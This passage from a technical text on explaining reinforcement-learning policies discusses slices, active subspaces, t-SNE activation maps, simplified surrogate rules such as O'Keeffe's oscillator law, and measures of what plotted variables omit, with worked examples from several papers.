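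This leaves little data. Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions, which make 36 pairs and so 36 boundary states. RoadRunner has 18 actions and 153 boundary states. Even 153 is few for a tree over 16 variables, which may partly explain why one RoadRunner tree matched its network in barely half of the states. Another problem is that the linear regression treats the action's number as a quantity. In one example it returns 6.37, which the method rounds down to action 6. The numbering is arbitrary, but renumbering the actions would produce a different policy.

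The 16 variables come from another network that compresses the screen image, and they have no known meaning. The tree for one Ms. Pac-Man agent begins by checking whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. A person can follow that step without learning anything about how the agent plays. The user study asked 30 people to work out the tree's action from the tree, which they could also do without learning how the agent plays.

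SILVER doesn't solve the problem of correlated variables either. Both versions use conditional Shapley values, and the extended version takes its boundary states from the visited ones. A car that braked when $x$ was above 0.5 would produce the same Shapley vectors, boundary states and actions as one that braked when $z$ was above 0.5. The readable rule could name $x$, $z$ or both, regardless of which one the network used.

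### Separating the variables in the simulator

When two variables match in every visited state, those states can't show which one the network uses. A product grid can show this, but it includes states the network was never trained on. In the linear example, a grid would correctly show that the network depends mostly on $z$. That dependence came from the random starting weights, so it isn't evidence that $z$ matters for the task.

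A simulator helps because the researcher can change $x$ alone in the middle of a run and watch what follows. Suppose the right action is $1 - x$ and the penalty is the square of the error. In normal runs, every value of $c$ gives zero penalty. If the researcher then raises $x$ to 0.7 while $z$ stays at 0.5, the rule $1 - x$ gives the correct action of 0.3, while $1 - z$ gives 0.5 and a penalty of 0.04. The mistake hardly matters if the system quickly brings $x$ and $z$ back together, but the penalty accumulates at every step if they stay apart.

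The size of the change should match something that could happen, such as a failed sensor or a sudden shock. If the variables can never vary separately, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, it makes no practical difference which one the network uses. Otherwise, the researcher can include disturbances that separate them in training. The reward then depends on $c$, so training can correct it, and a plot over mixed states shows behaviour that the network has learned.

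*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying recordings of an expert, in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well that the network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the road. A plot of its actions on the recorded states would look excellent, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car may not brake for a pedestrian. The paper's remedy is to train a network that can work with any selection of its inputs switched off, then choose which inputs to switch off by letting the network act in the environment or by asking the expert.

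Wolf's training already separates two of the climate variables to some extent, because each episode draws its starting values of $A$ (about 196 to 293 gigatonnes) and $Y$ (about 57 to 86 trillion dollars) independently. The agents therefore trained on high carbon with low output as well as the more usual combinations, which makes the map of first actions easier to trust than the SHAP plots. $S$ always starts at the same value, because varying it made learning much harder, so its effect is visible only later in the episodes, when all three variables have changed together. To isolate its effect, one could stop a run after, say, 50 years, halve $S$ without changing $A$ or $Y$, and see whether the agent goes back to making renewables cheaper.

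## Robots and game players: axes found by computation

The climate model has three named state variables. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane, has 17, mostly angles and speeds, and its policy sets six torques. Plotting a slice for every pair of variables would take 136 panels per torque. Few of them would be informative, because running depends on many joints moving together. Changing two variables while holding the other 15 fixed soon puts the robot in a posture it never takes. A program can instead compute axes that combine all the variables.

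### A plane through three visited states

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cut HalfCheetah's 17-dimensional state space with a plane through three states from one episode. If the states are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, every point on the plane has the form

$$s(\alpha, \beta) = p_1 + \alpha\,(p_2 - p_1) + \beta\,(p_3 - p_1).$$

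This is still a slice, but it fixes 15 combinations of variables instead of 15 single variables. It also passes through at least three real states, which a slice at arbitrary settings may not.

Away from the three states used to define it, the plane can include states that the robot never visits. A swinging pendulum, whose state is its position and speed, is a simple example. At the two ends of its swing, it is at positions 1 and $-1$ with speed zero. The midpoint between those states is position 0 with speed zero, which is a pendulum hanging still, but a swinging pendulum passes the middle at its top speed. Running is also a cycle, so the area between three moments of a stride on the plane may include a state that the robot never reaches.

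Cohan and colleagues used the plane to see how the network divides up the state space. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. As long as the same neurons stay on, with outputs above zero, the torques are a linear function of the state,

$$\pi(s) = W_r\, s + b_r,$$

where $r$ labels the region in which that pattern of neurons holds. Crossing a boundary turns a neuron on or off and changes the slope. One might expect training to cut the space more finely where the robot spends its time, since smaller regions allow finer control.

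Cohan and colleagues drew the regions of a network with two layers of 32 neurons, first on planes through three states from the trained policy's episode and then on planes through three states from an episode of random actions. The regions looked about equally fine in both. If anything, the chosen states lay where the regions were larger. These are impressions from a few planes, but the researchers also counted how often whole episodes crossed region boundaries. Along the path of HalfCheetah's final policy, the number of crossings rose by only about 50% during training. The density of crossings, per neuron and per unit of distance, was in the same range along paths of random actions.

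A curve from a ReLU policy therefore doesn't become much more detailed where the network has had more training, and readers can't use its kinks to judge which part of the plot to trust.

The colours on these maps are random and only distinguish the regions, so two regions of similar colour may have very different torques. Some boundaries also matter more than others, as they did in the hand-built network for the double integrator. Colouring the plane by torque would show what the policy does there, but it would take six pictures, one for each torque.

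### Directions that change the action

Three random states give a plane that has no particular connection to the policy's decisions. The method of active subspaces looks for the directions in which the action changes most. At each of $n$ test states, a program computes the vector $\nabla\pi(s_k)$, which lists the derivative of the action with respect to every state variable. It multiplies each vector by its own transpose and averages the resulting matrices:

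$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla\pi(s_k)\,\nabla\pi(s_k)^{\top}.$$

The axes are the eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest eigenvalues. If $w_i$ is an eigenvector of length 1, its eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(w_i \cdot \nabla\pi(s_k)\big)^2,$$

the average squared slope of the action along $w_i$. One then plots the action against $w_1 \cdot s$, or colours a map with axes $w_1 \cdot s$ and $w_2 \cdot s$.

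For example, let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let an invented policy be

$$a = (x+z)^2 + 0.1\,y.$$

Its derivatives are $2(x+z)$, $0.1$ and $2(x+z)$. Since $(x+z)^2$ averages 2, the matrix over many states is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 & 8\\ 0 & 0.01 & 0\\ 8 & 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 16, 0.01 and 0. The leading direction weights $x$ and $z$ equally and ignores $y$. A plot of the action against $x+z$ is a parabola with a little scatter from $y$, whereas a plot against $x$ alone would be a cloud.

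Squaring the derivatives before averaging them keeps the slopes in $x$ and $z$, which are negative as often as positive, from cancelling. Without squaring, the average would be $(0, 0.1, 0)$, which wrongly points to $y$, the variable that hardly matters.

For a ReLU network, the derivatives are constant within each region. Adding up the matrices for all the torques then gives

$$C = \sum_r p_r\, W_r^{\top} W_r,$$

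where $p_r$ is the share of test states in region $r$. Unlike a count of regions, this sum gives little weight to a boundary where the slope barely changes.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a more common way to compute axes. It finds the directions in which the states vary most and does not use the actions. If $x$ ranges over $\pm 10$ and $z$ over $\pm 1$, PCA puts $x$ on the first axis even if the policy uses only $z$. PCA axes therefore suit a plot of where the robot goes, but not one of how its action depends on the state.

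The directions in an active subspace depend on the units of the variables. Measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians makes the derivative with respect to it about 57 times smaller and the squared derivative about 3,300 times smaller. Dividing each variable by its typical spread is a reasonable remedy. The method also fails on a policy that always pushes at full force. The slope of such a policy is zero everywhere except where the force reverses, so $C$ is zero and gives no direction. The analysis would have to use the network's underlying score for each force instead of the force itself.

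An average also hides directions that matter only in rare emergencies. Suppose the action has a slope of 10 along some direction in one state out of 10,000 and doesn't depend on that direction in the others. The direction contributes $100/10{,}000 = 0.01$ to the eigenvalue, no more than $y$ contributes in the example. An engineer would drop it from the plot, although the policy's response along it could prevent a fall.

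Variables that move together also cause problems for this method. The earlier rule $a = 1 - x + c(x-z)$ has derivatives $-1+c$ and $-c$ with respect to $x$ and $z$. The method returns $x$ if $c$ is 0 and $z$ if $c$ is 1, so the random starting weights may have determined the axis.

### How many dimensions the reachable states fill

Whether two axes and a colour could be enough depends partly on how many dimensions the reachable states fill. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves that the states a policy can reach within a short time from a given start lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, of at most $2d_a + 1$ dimensions, where $d_a$ is the number of actions. This limit does not depend on the number of state variables.

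The proof assumes a system without randomness in which the actions enter linearly:

$$\dot{s} = g(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{d_a} h_i(s)\, a_i.$$

Here $g$ is the system's motion on its own, and $h_i$ is the direction in which action $i$ pushes it. The pushes give $d_a$ directions. Each push changes direction slightly as the state moves, which adds at most $d_a$ more. The system's own motion adds one curved path, for a total of at most $2d_a + 1$. The approximation error grows with the cube of the elapsed time, so the result applies only to short stretches of an episode.

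The assumptions are strict. The network has one hidden layer whose width tends to infinity, its output is linear in the trained weights, and training takes vanishingly small steps with exact knowledge of how each action affects future reward. When Tiwari and colleagues compared linearised networks with ordinary ones on the Cheetah robot, the rewards matched throughout training only at widths above about 33,000 neurons. Cohan and colleagues studied networks with 32 to 192 neurons in total.

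They also tested the limit on ordinary trained networks with one hidden layer. For four simulated robots, they sampled states from test episodes and estimated the dimension with a standard method based on distances between neighbouring points. Every estimate was below $2d_a+1$. In another test, they used a linear system with one action and 3 to 10 state variables. A controller free to vary its action over time could steer this system to any state, but the states reached under random networks from the linearised family filled at most about three dimensions. The restriction therefore comes from the policies as well as the physics.

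For HalfCheetah, which has six torques, the theorem's limit is 13 of the 17 dimensions, so it gives little reason to expect a two-dimensional plot to work. The theorem also pools the states reached by networks with different random initial weights. A single fixed policy in a deterministic system traces one curve from each starting state. The other dimensions in a plot of its episodes come from having many starting states, which the theorem doesn't cover.

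Even a small dimension wouldn't guarantee that a few axes are enough, because PCA and active subspaces can only produce straight axes. A closed loop has one dimension but needs two straight axes, and a curve that bends through all 17 variables may need 17.

### Slices over commands

A robot that works from camera images has no short list of state variables to plot, but the parts of its command still have names. In *Progress Predicts Policy*, Zhong and Lee (2026) hold the state fixed and put two parts of the command on the axes. The glyphs on Racetrack did something similar for nine separate actions, but here the command is continuous, with three numbers for moving the robot's hand, three for turning it, and a signal to open or close the gripper.

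The network gives each possible movement $u$ a score $Q(u)$, which depends on the camera images and on an instruction in words. The robot then moves in the direction in which the score rises fastest,

$$u = u_0 + \eta\, \nabla_u Q(u_0),$$

where $u_0$ is a fixed reference command (the median command in the training data) and $\eta$ is a positive step size that the network also learns. In the plots, the axes are the horizontal parts of the movement, $u_x$ and $u_y$, and colour shows how far the score rises or falls compared with the reference. One arrow shows the command of a human expert in the same state and another shows the network's direction.

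Both arrows have six components, but the page has room for two. The captured fraction is the share of an arrow's squared length that lies in the plotted plane:

$$f = \frac{v_x^2 + v_y^2}{\|v\|^2}.$$

Two arrows with components $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$ and no rotation both have a captured fraction of 0.36. They look identical on the page, though one raises the hand and the other lowers it, and the angle between them is about 106° (cosine $-0.28$). For a random direction, the captured fraction averages one third in six dimensions and 12% in HalfCheetah's 17.

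Zhong and Lee guard against this mistake by giving the cosine between the network's direction and the expert's command over all six dimensions. Adding the captured fraction would tell viewers how much of each arrow the plot shows. They also chose the plotted states by a rule, one for each group of tasks, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. Comparing arrow lengths between panels is riskier, because some panels are zoomed in and their arrows are shortened.

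The plots show why it isn't enough to teach the network how far along a task is. One version learned only from timing labels, which record how much of a demonstration had passed at each moment. It ordered the moments almost perfectly, but its score rose in directions that had little to do with the expert's commands. Other versions learned from the commands. The table compares three versions on simulated manipulation tasks, with cosines averaged over 7,849 states from the training demonstrations.

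| What trained the score | Average cosine with the expert | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Timing labels only | 0.225 | 0.05% |
| Timing labels and expert commands, with the image-processing and prediction networks frozen | 0.947 | 5.0% |
| Timing labels and expert commands, with all networks trained | 0.995 | 43.5% |

A cosine of 0.947 is an angle of about 19 degrees, so the partly frozen network's arrows would look well aligned in most panels. The network still failed in 95% of episodes. The panels and cosines cover only states from demonstrations, but a robot acting on its own drifts into other states, where its arrows may be less well aligned. The same problem affects any plot that uses only recorded expert data.

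The colours away from the centre of these maps are also easy to misread, because the area with the highest score may not contain the best command. When Zhong and Lee made the robot search for the highest-scoring command, it failed in all 2,000 episodes. In a replay of 385 decisions from demonstrations, the search found a command that scored higher than the expert's in 96% of states, but its average cosine with the expert's command was only 0.17. Training had shaped the score's slope at the reference command but had not made the score reliable for large movements.

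### Mapping a game player's activations

A slice over two pixels of a video game would reveal little, so researchers often plot the network's activations (the outputs of its neurons) instead. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) did this for networks trained by deep Q-learning on three Atari games.

The researchers recorded 120,000 game states for a network and, for each state, the outputs of the 512 neurons in its last hidden layer. They used PCA to reduce the 512 numbers to 50, then used t-SNE to plot each state as a point on a two-dimensional map, keeping states with similar activations close together. To find out what the groups of points had in common, they coloured the points by hand-coded features, such as the position of the ball or the amount of oxygen left. They could also click on a point to see its game screen.

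In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the bricks so that the ball bounces around above them. On the map, states in which the network was still digging on the left formed one set of clusters, and states after the tunnel was open formed another. Following the game from state to state showed that once play entered the digging clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished. Colouring the map by time also showed that the network played poorly when few bricks were left, with the ball repeating the same path without hitting any.

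In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The network scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Its estimates of future reward depended on oxygen and enemies but did not rise when it had a diver on board, and it never collected more than two of the six divers needed for the large bonus. In Pacman, the network gave low estimates to states with a bonus box in view. The box was worth 100 points, but training capped every reward at 1, so it counted the same as a 1-point brick. The maps thus helped connect weaknesses in the policy with the rewards used in training.

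Some colour gradients on such a map are almost guaranteed. The last hidden layer feeds directly into the estimate for each action,

$$Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a,$$

where $h(s)$ lists the activations. Two states with nearly equal activations must therefore have nearly equal estimates, and colouring the map by those estimates will usually give smooth patches. A gradient in oxygen is more informative, since nothing in the formula requires it.

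### What the positions on the map mean

The axes of a t-SNE map have no units and no names. The method first turns the distances between activations into probabilities that state $i$ would pick state $j$ as its neighbour,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\|h_i - h_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)},$$

and averages the two directions to get $p_{ij}$. It does the same for the points $y_i$ on the map, with a formula that falls off more slowly:

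$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2\right)^{-1}}.$$

Then it moves the points around to make $\sum p_{ij} \log (p_{ij}/q_{ij})$ as small as possible.

This sum depends on the map points only through the distances between them, so rotating or reflecting the map does not change it, and a point's horizontal position has no meaning by itself. The method also chooses each $\sigma_i$ so that every state has about the same effective number of neighbours. This makes $\sigma_i$ small in a tight group and large in a loose one, so the two groups can come out the same size on the map.

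Distances between clusters are even less reliable. The exponential is $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, for two states $10\sigma$ apart, and $e^{-5000}$ for two states $100\sigma$ apart. Both are practically zero, so the method hardly distinguishes a group that is somewhat different from one that is completely different. A wide gap on the map therefore may not reflect a large change in strategy.

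Zahavy and colleagues' better-supported findings don't depend on these distances. The order in which the game moves between clusters comes from the recorded play, and the screens show what the states in a cluster share. For Pacman, they also plotted when the network collected each of the four bonus bricks. It collected them at very specific times and in a fixed order, which anyone could confirm without the map.

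A standard t-SNE map contains only the states the method received, so it can't show what the policy would do in a situation missing from the recorded games. A blank spot between two clusters doesn't correspond to any particular state, whereas every point on a slice has an action.

### Structure without training

An orderly map may not be evidence that the network has learned to organise its task. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues, 2021) compared trained networks with networks whose weights were still random. The task was for a simulated robot arm to pick up an object from a tray. Some networks received camera images, and others received a short code from an autoencoder, a separate network trained beforehand to compress such images and reconstruct them.

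Each plot covers three episodes in which the arm picked up the object. PCA reduces the 64 outputs at the end of the network's shared layers to three dimensions, giving one point for each action. An episode has at most 40 actions, so a plot has at most about 120 points. The colour of a point shows the reward, which is slightly negative, gets closer to zero as the gripper approaches the object, and is large when the arm succeeds.

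Both kinds of trained network placed states with similar rewards close together. A network with random weights did the same when it received the compressed codes, and this held for four ways of drawing the weights. The network with random weights that received images showed no such structure.

The likely reason is that a layer with random weights still gives similar outputs for similar inputs. During a successful episode, the gripper moves steadily towards the object, and if the code changes steadily too, the activations follow a smooth path along which the reward rises. This is less true of raw images, because the number of pixels that change is a poor measure of how much closer the gripper has come.

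McInroe and colleagues conclude instead that good input codes help a network learn faster by giving it an organised start. When the object was always in the same place, the networks that received codes succeeded almost every time after 10,000 training episodes, compared with about 20% for those that received images. That fits their explanation. But an orderly map can't show that a network has learned a policy, since an untrained network can produce one. They also judged the maps' order by eye. A numerical score, such as how well each point's neighbours predict its reward, would show whether training added anything to the structure already in the codes.

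This warning also applies, less strongly, to plots over state variables. In the three-species fishery, the colours separated because the catch depended on the predator stock $Z$. An untrained network would normally show some separation on the same grid, perhaps faint, because its random weights on $Z$ are almost never zero. The plotted catches are the network's real outputs, so the dependence exists whatever caused it. The claim that it arose through training rather than by chance needs further evidence. Plotting ten untrained networks alongside ten trained ones would help. If all the trained networks fished harder when $Z$ was high, while some untrained ones fished harder and others less, chance would be a poor explanation.

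### Simplified models and new kinds of data

PCA discards the directions in which the recorded activations vary least. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested what this can miss. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on controlled tasks that included matching brackets and completing computer code. They then simplified the networks' internal representations, for example by keeping only a few leading directions or replacing similar vectors with one typical vector, and compared the simplified networks' outputs with those of the originals.

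The simplified versions tended to match the original networks well on data like the training data, but less well on new kinds of data, such as more deeply nested brackets. In some tests the original network handled the new data and its simplified version failed, while in others the simplified version did better. An explanation based on the simplified version could therefore make a network look less or more capable than it is.

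As an invented example of one way this can happen, suppose a network's output is $h_1 + h_2$. On familiar data, $h_1$ ranges from $-1$ to 1 while $h_2$ stays within 0.01 of zero. PCA keeps $h_1$ and drops $h_2$, which changes the output by at most 0.01. If $h_2$ reaches 1 on new data, the simplified network is wrong by 1, an error that testing on the familiar data would not have revealed.

The result applies most directly to policy plots that show a simplified copy of the network, such as the smoothed fishery policy or the trees fitted to the spacecraft lander. A copy that matches the network in ordinary episodes may differ from it after a shock, and testing only in ordinary episodes won't reveal the difference. A plain slice of the original network avoids this problem.

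A plot on a plane through three states or along two active directions can show the network's exact outputs, but the computed axes depend on which states went into the computation. If those states include no stumbles, the plot may miss the directions that matter for recovering from one. Recomputing the axes from episodes in which someone pushes the robot would show whether they change.

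## Coupled oscillators: measuring what the chosen variables leave out

A plot on a few axes doesn't show how much the omitted variables matter, whether a person or a program chose the axes. One way to measure this is to build a controller that uses only the chosen variables, run the system with it, and compare the results with those of the full network. *Learning to Synchronize in Minimum Time* (O'Keeffe, 2026) does this for a network that brings oscillators into step.

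### The task and the greedy rule

Each oscillator is a point moving around a circle, and its phase $\theta_i$ is its angle. The $N$ oscillators are identical, and each one pulls on all the others:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = u_i + \frac{K}{N}\big[\sin(\theta_1 - \theta_i) + \dots + \sin(\theta_N - \theta_i)\big].$$

$K$ is the strength of the pull, and $u_i$ is the push that the controller gives oscillator $i$. The controller has limited power, so $\sum_i u_i^2$ can't exceed $P$. O'Keeffe sets both $K$ and $P$ to 1.

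The average position of the points lies at a distance $r$ from the centre of the circle, in the direction $\psi$:

$$r e^{\mathrm{i}\psi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{i}\theta_j}.$$

If all the phases agree, $r$ is 1, and if they are spread evenly, it is 0. The task is to reach $r = 0.95$ as quickly as possible. The oscillators would almost always synchronise without help, so the controller only saves time.

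Let $\phi_i = \theta_i - \psi$ be the angle of oscillator $i$ relative to the average direction $\psi$. Moving oscillator $i$ forward changes $r$ at a rate of $-\frac{1}{N}\sin\phi_i$, so $r$ rises fastest when $u_i \propto -\sin\phi_i$. O'Keeffe uses this greedy rule as the baseline.

For two oscillators, no rule is faster than the greedy rule. Three oscillators have two phase differences, so a two-dimensional map shows every state, and a program can compute the exact minimum time for each one. The contours of $r$ on this map don't match the contours of minimum time, so $r$ alone doesn't determine the time remaining. Among states with nearly the same $r$, the minimum times span 22% of their average with three oscillators and 40% with four. The computed solution's mean time is 1.0% shorter than the greedy rule's with three oscillators and 3.5% shorter with four. With more than four oscillators,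 the grid becomes too large to compute.

### A network that sets six coefficients

For larger groups, O'Keeffe trained a network with 5,191 weights. The network doesn't choose each push separately. It sets the six coefficients in

$$u_i \propto \sum_{k=1}^{3}\big[a_k \sin k\phi_i + b_k \cos k\phi_i\big].$$

The terms with $k = 1$, 2 and 3 are the first, second and third harmonics, which repeat once, twice and three times around the circle. The program then subtracts the average push, which would only rotate the whole group, and scales the pushes to use all the available power. The greedy rule is the case where $a_1 = -1$ and the other coefficients are zero.

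This form is easy to plot because, in any one state, a single curve of push against $\phi$ applies to every oscillator. The network changes that curve as the state changes.

The network receives eight numbers however many oscillators there are, so the same network can control 10 or 100. On 5,000 starting states that O'Keeffe held out of training, it cut the mean time by 10.7% with 10 oscillators (from 1.927 to 1.721) and by 12.0% with 100 (from 4.675 to 4.115).

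### The five collective variables

O'Keeffe tested how much the coefficients need to depend on five of the network's inputs. One is $r$. The others are averages over all the oscillators:

$$w = \langle\cos 2\phi\rangle, \quad v = \langle\sin 2\phi\rangle, \quad c_3 = \langle\cos 3\phi\rangle, \quad s_3 = \langle\sin 3\phi\rangle.$$

The variable $w$ is 1 when every oscillator is at the average direction or directly opposite it, and $-1$ when they are all at right angles to it. The variable $v$ measures one kind of lopsidedness. Three oscillators at 90°, −30° and −30° give $v = -0.58$, and their mirror image gives $v = 0.58$, but $r$ and $w$ are the same for both. The variables $c_3$ and $s_3$ describe patterns that repeat three times around the circle. In the mirror image, $s_3$ changes sign and $c_3$ stays the same.

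Reflecting all the phases should reverse all the pushes. The sine terms reverse automatically, but a cosine term reverses only if its coefficient changes sign. A rule that uses only $r$ and $w$ can't change the sign, because $r$ and $w$ are the same for a state and its mirror image.

The same problem would affect a plot of $b_1$ against $r$. If the network respects the symmetry, the points lie equally above and below zero, so the cosine term appears to have no effect on average. Colouring the points by $v$ could reveal the pattern. O'Keeffe did find that every cosine coefficient averages zero, while $a_2$ stays near 0.5 and $a_3$ near $-0.25$, almost regardless of $r$ and $N$.

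### Restricting the variables

O'Keeffe fitted simpler rules to the network's controls, letting each rule's coefficients depend only on certain variables, and then timed each rule in place of the network on held-out starting states. The table shows how much of the network's advantage over the greedy rule each one kept, and the column headings list those variables.

| Oscillators | None (constants) | Only $r$ | $r$ and $w$ | $r$, $w$ and $v$ | All five |
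|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 81% | 79% | 92% | 96% |
| 100 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 97% | 100% |

Only $r$ was tested alone, and it added almost nothing. Adding $v$ made the largest difference, as expected from the mirror argument, but the rule already included $r$ and $w$, so the table doesn't show how much $v$ would add alone.

With 10 oscillators, adding $w$ lowered the share from 81% to 79%. A rule that takes $w$ as an input doesn't have to use it, so the fastest rule with $w$ can't be slower than the fastest without it. The share probably dropped because the rules were fitted to the network's pushes, and a rule that matches those pushes more closely isn't always faster.

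In the full affine rule, each coefficient is a constant plus a weighted sum of the five variables. Six coefficients with six numbers each would make 36, but only the coefficients' relative sizes matter, so fixing $a_1$ at $-1$ would leave the 30 numbers that O'Keeffe counts. O'Keeffe fitted the rule at one population size and used it unchanged at the others, and it kept 97–100% of the network's gain for 3 to 100 oscillators. The 96% in the table is slightly below that range, so it may come from a different fit or set of test runs.

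The percentages for small groups are also sensitive to small changes in mean time. With three oscillators, the network lowers the mean time only from 0.765 to 0.758, so a change of 0.001 in either the rule's or the network's mean time would move the share by about 14 percentage points.

### A law with two constants

O'Keeffe then removed the cosine terms and made the coefficients constant. The push on an oscillator at angle $\phi$ is then proportional to

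$$f(\phi) = a_2\sin 2\phi + a_3\sin 3\phi - \sin\phi,$$

with $a_2$ between 0.65 and 0.75 and $a_3$ between $-0.35$ and $-0.25$. O'Keeffe reports that this law kept 84% of the network's gain with 10 oscillators and 99% with 100. (The published mean times give 86% for 10.) It did better than the constants in the table, even though it has fewer of them, probably because O'Keeffe chose these two for speed instead of similarity to the network.

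The curve of push against $\phi$ shows how the law differs from the greedy rule. The greedy rule pushes equally hard on an oscillator 10° from the average direction and on one at 170°, almost opposite. With $a_2 = 0.7$ and $a_3 = -0.3$, and before the average push is subtracted, the law pushes the one at 170° nearly seven times as hard as the one at 10°. It therefore uses more of its power than the greedy rule does on oscillators far from the average direction.

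O'Keeffe uses $w$ to explain how the network saves time. With $K = P = 1$, the pull between oscillators raises $r$ at a rate of $r(1-w)/2$, and the controller can add at most $\sqrt{(1-w)/2N}$. Both increase as $w$ falls. With 10 oscillators, the network keeps $w$ about 0.13 lower than the greedy rule does at the same $r$. This reduces the immediate rise in $r$ by about 5% but shortens the total time by more than twice that percentage.

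So $w$ helps explain why the control works, even though the coefficients barely need to depend on it. Someone who chose axes using only the table would drop $w$, but plotting each run over $r$ and $w$ would show how the paths under the network and the greedy rule differ.

A law with only the second harmonic kept 62% of the gain with 10 oscillators and 65% with 100. Letting its coefficient vary with $r$ raised these to 68% and 71%. O'Keeffe attributes the remaining 30% or so to dependence on $w$. But the two-constant law doesn't use $w$ and kept 99% of the gain with 100 oscillators, so most of the missing gain in that case must come from the third harmonic.

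### Two ways to measure what a plot omits

O'Keeffe's percentages measure performance. A plot also has a more direct measure, the share of the variation in the action that the plotted variables explain. If $s_S$ stands for their values, this share is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[a \mid s_S]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)},$$

where $E[a \mid s_S]$ is the average action among visited states with those values. The rest of the variance is the vertical spread around these averages, so if all the points at each position and colour coincide, the share is 100%.

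To estimate it, a researcher can sort visited states into bins by the plotted variables and average the action in each bin. Each bin needs many states, because a bin with only one has no spread, and bins that small would give 100% for any choice of variables.

The share of performance retained is

$$\frac{J_{\text{reduced}} - J_{\text{base}}}{J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{base}}},$$

where $J$ is the average reward of the restricted controller, the baseline or the full network. For the oscillators, the reward is minus the time taken. With 10 oscillators, the two-constant law retains

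$$\frac{1.927 - 1.749}{1.927 - 1.721} = 0.86.$$

This number depends on the baseline. If the baseline took 3.0 units of time instead of 1.927, the same law would retain 98%.

The result also depends on how the researcher builds the restricted controller. The average action $E[a \mid s_S]$, which conditional Shapley values also use, stays as close as possible to the original policy. Training a new policy on fewer variables shows what a policy can achieve with those variables, but Beechey and colleagues point out that this solves a different problem and that the new policy may not act as the original would without the missing information.

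### When the two measures disagree

Suppose a car's speed is too low ($x = -1$) half the time and too high ($x = 1$) the other half. The network normally accelerates ($a = 1$) when the car is slow and brakes ($a = -1$) when it is fast. At either speed, an obstacle appears ahead in one step out of 100, and the network brakes. A plot of $a$ against $x$ leaves out the obstacle.

When the car is fast, the action is always $-1$. When it is slow, the average action is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$. The variance of these two averages is 0.9801 and the total variance is 0.9999, so speed explains 98% of the variation in the action.

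Suppose the restricted controller drives the car using the average action. Each run has one obstacle, the network scores 100 points, and a baseline that crawls along scores 40. If the car is slow when it meets the obstacle, the restricted controller accelerates, crashes and scores 0. If this happens in half the runs and the controller scores 100 in the rest, its average is 50. It then retains only $(50-40)/(100-40)$, or about 17%, of the network's advantage over the baseline.

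The oscillators are a real example of a small part of the control that matters a great deal. With 10 oscillators, $a_2 = 0.65$ and $a_3 = -0.25$ work well. If the phases are evenly spread, the third harmonic ($a_3$) makes up only 4% of the total squared push. Yet when O'Keeffe removed it and kept $a_2$ at 0.65 or higher, every run got stuck at $r \approx 0.9417$, just short of the target.

The first two harmonics, $-\sin\phi + 0.65\sin 2\phi$, sum to about $0.3\phi$ for small $\phi$, so they push oscillators away from the average direction. Suppose the oscillators split into two groups of five, at $\phi$ and $-\phi$. The controller pushes each oscillator outwards with strength $1/\sqrt{10} = 0.316$, while the other oscillators pull it inwards with strength $\sin\phi\cos\phi$. The two balance at about 19.6°, where $r = 0.942$. Restoring the third harmonic changes the push near the average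 direction to about $-0.45\phi$, which is inwards.

The measures can also disagree the other way, when much of the variation in the action has little effect. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues tested this in *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) on CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They replaced some of the policy's decisions with a default, repeating the previous action, and ranked states by how strongly the replacements were linked to failure. They then used the policy only in the top-ranked states and the default elsewhere. This combination recovered 90% of the original reward, with the policy choosing the action in about 22% of steps.

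The pole is usually near the centre, but decisions matter most when it is close to falling. The share of variance explained gives the most weight to common states, so it can fail to reflect those decisions. CartPole is an unusually clear case. In several Atari games, the original policy had to act in more than 90% of steps to recover the same share of its reward.

An average reward can also hide rare failures, so it helps to check the slowest runs. With 10 oscillators, the slowest 1% of runs took at least 3.360 under the greedy rule, 2.465 under the network and 2.530 under the two-constant law. By this measure, the law kept 93% of the network's gain over the greedy rule, which suggests that its good average doesn't hide a group of very slow runs.

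### Choosing axes with knockoffs

Both measures can score a set of variables, but trying every set soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. With 47 variables, there are about 141 trillion sets. *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to find a small set from recorded states, actions and rewards.

Ma and colleagues look for the smallest set of variables such that the expected reward and the set's next values depend only on the set's current values and the action. They prove that some optimal policy then needs only those variables.

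Their method first selects variables that help predict the immediate reward. It then selects variables that help predict the next values of those already chosen, and repeats this step until it finds no more. Because records close together in time are related, the method splits the data into subsets of widely spaced records, runs the selection on each subset, and takes a majority vote.

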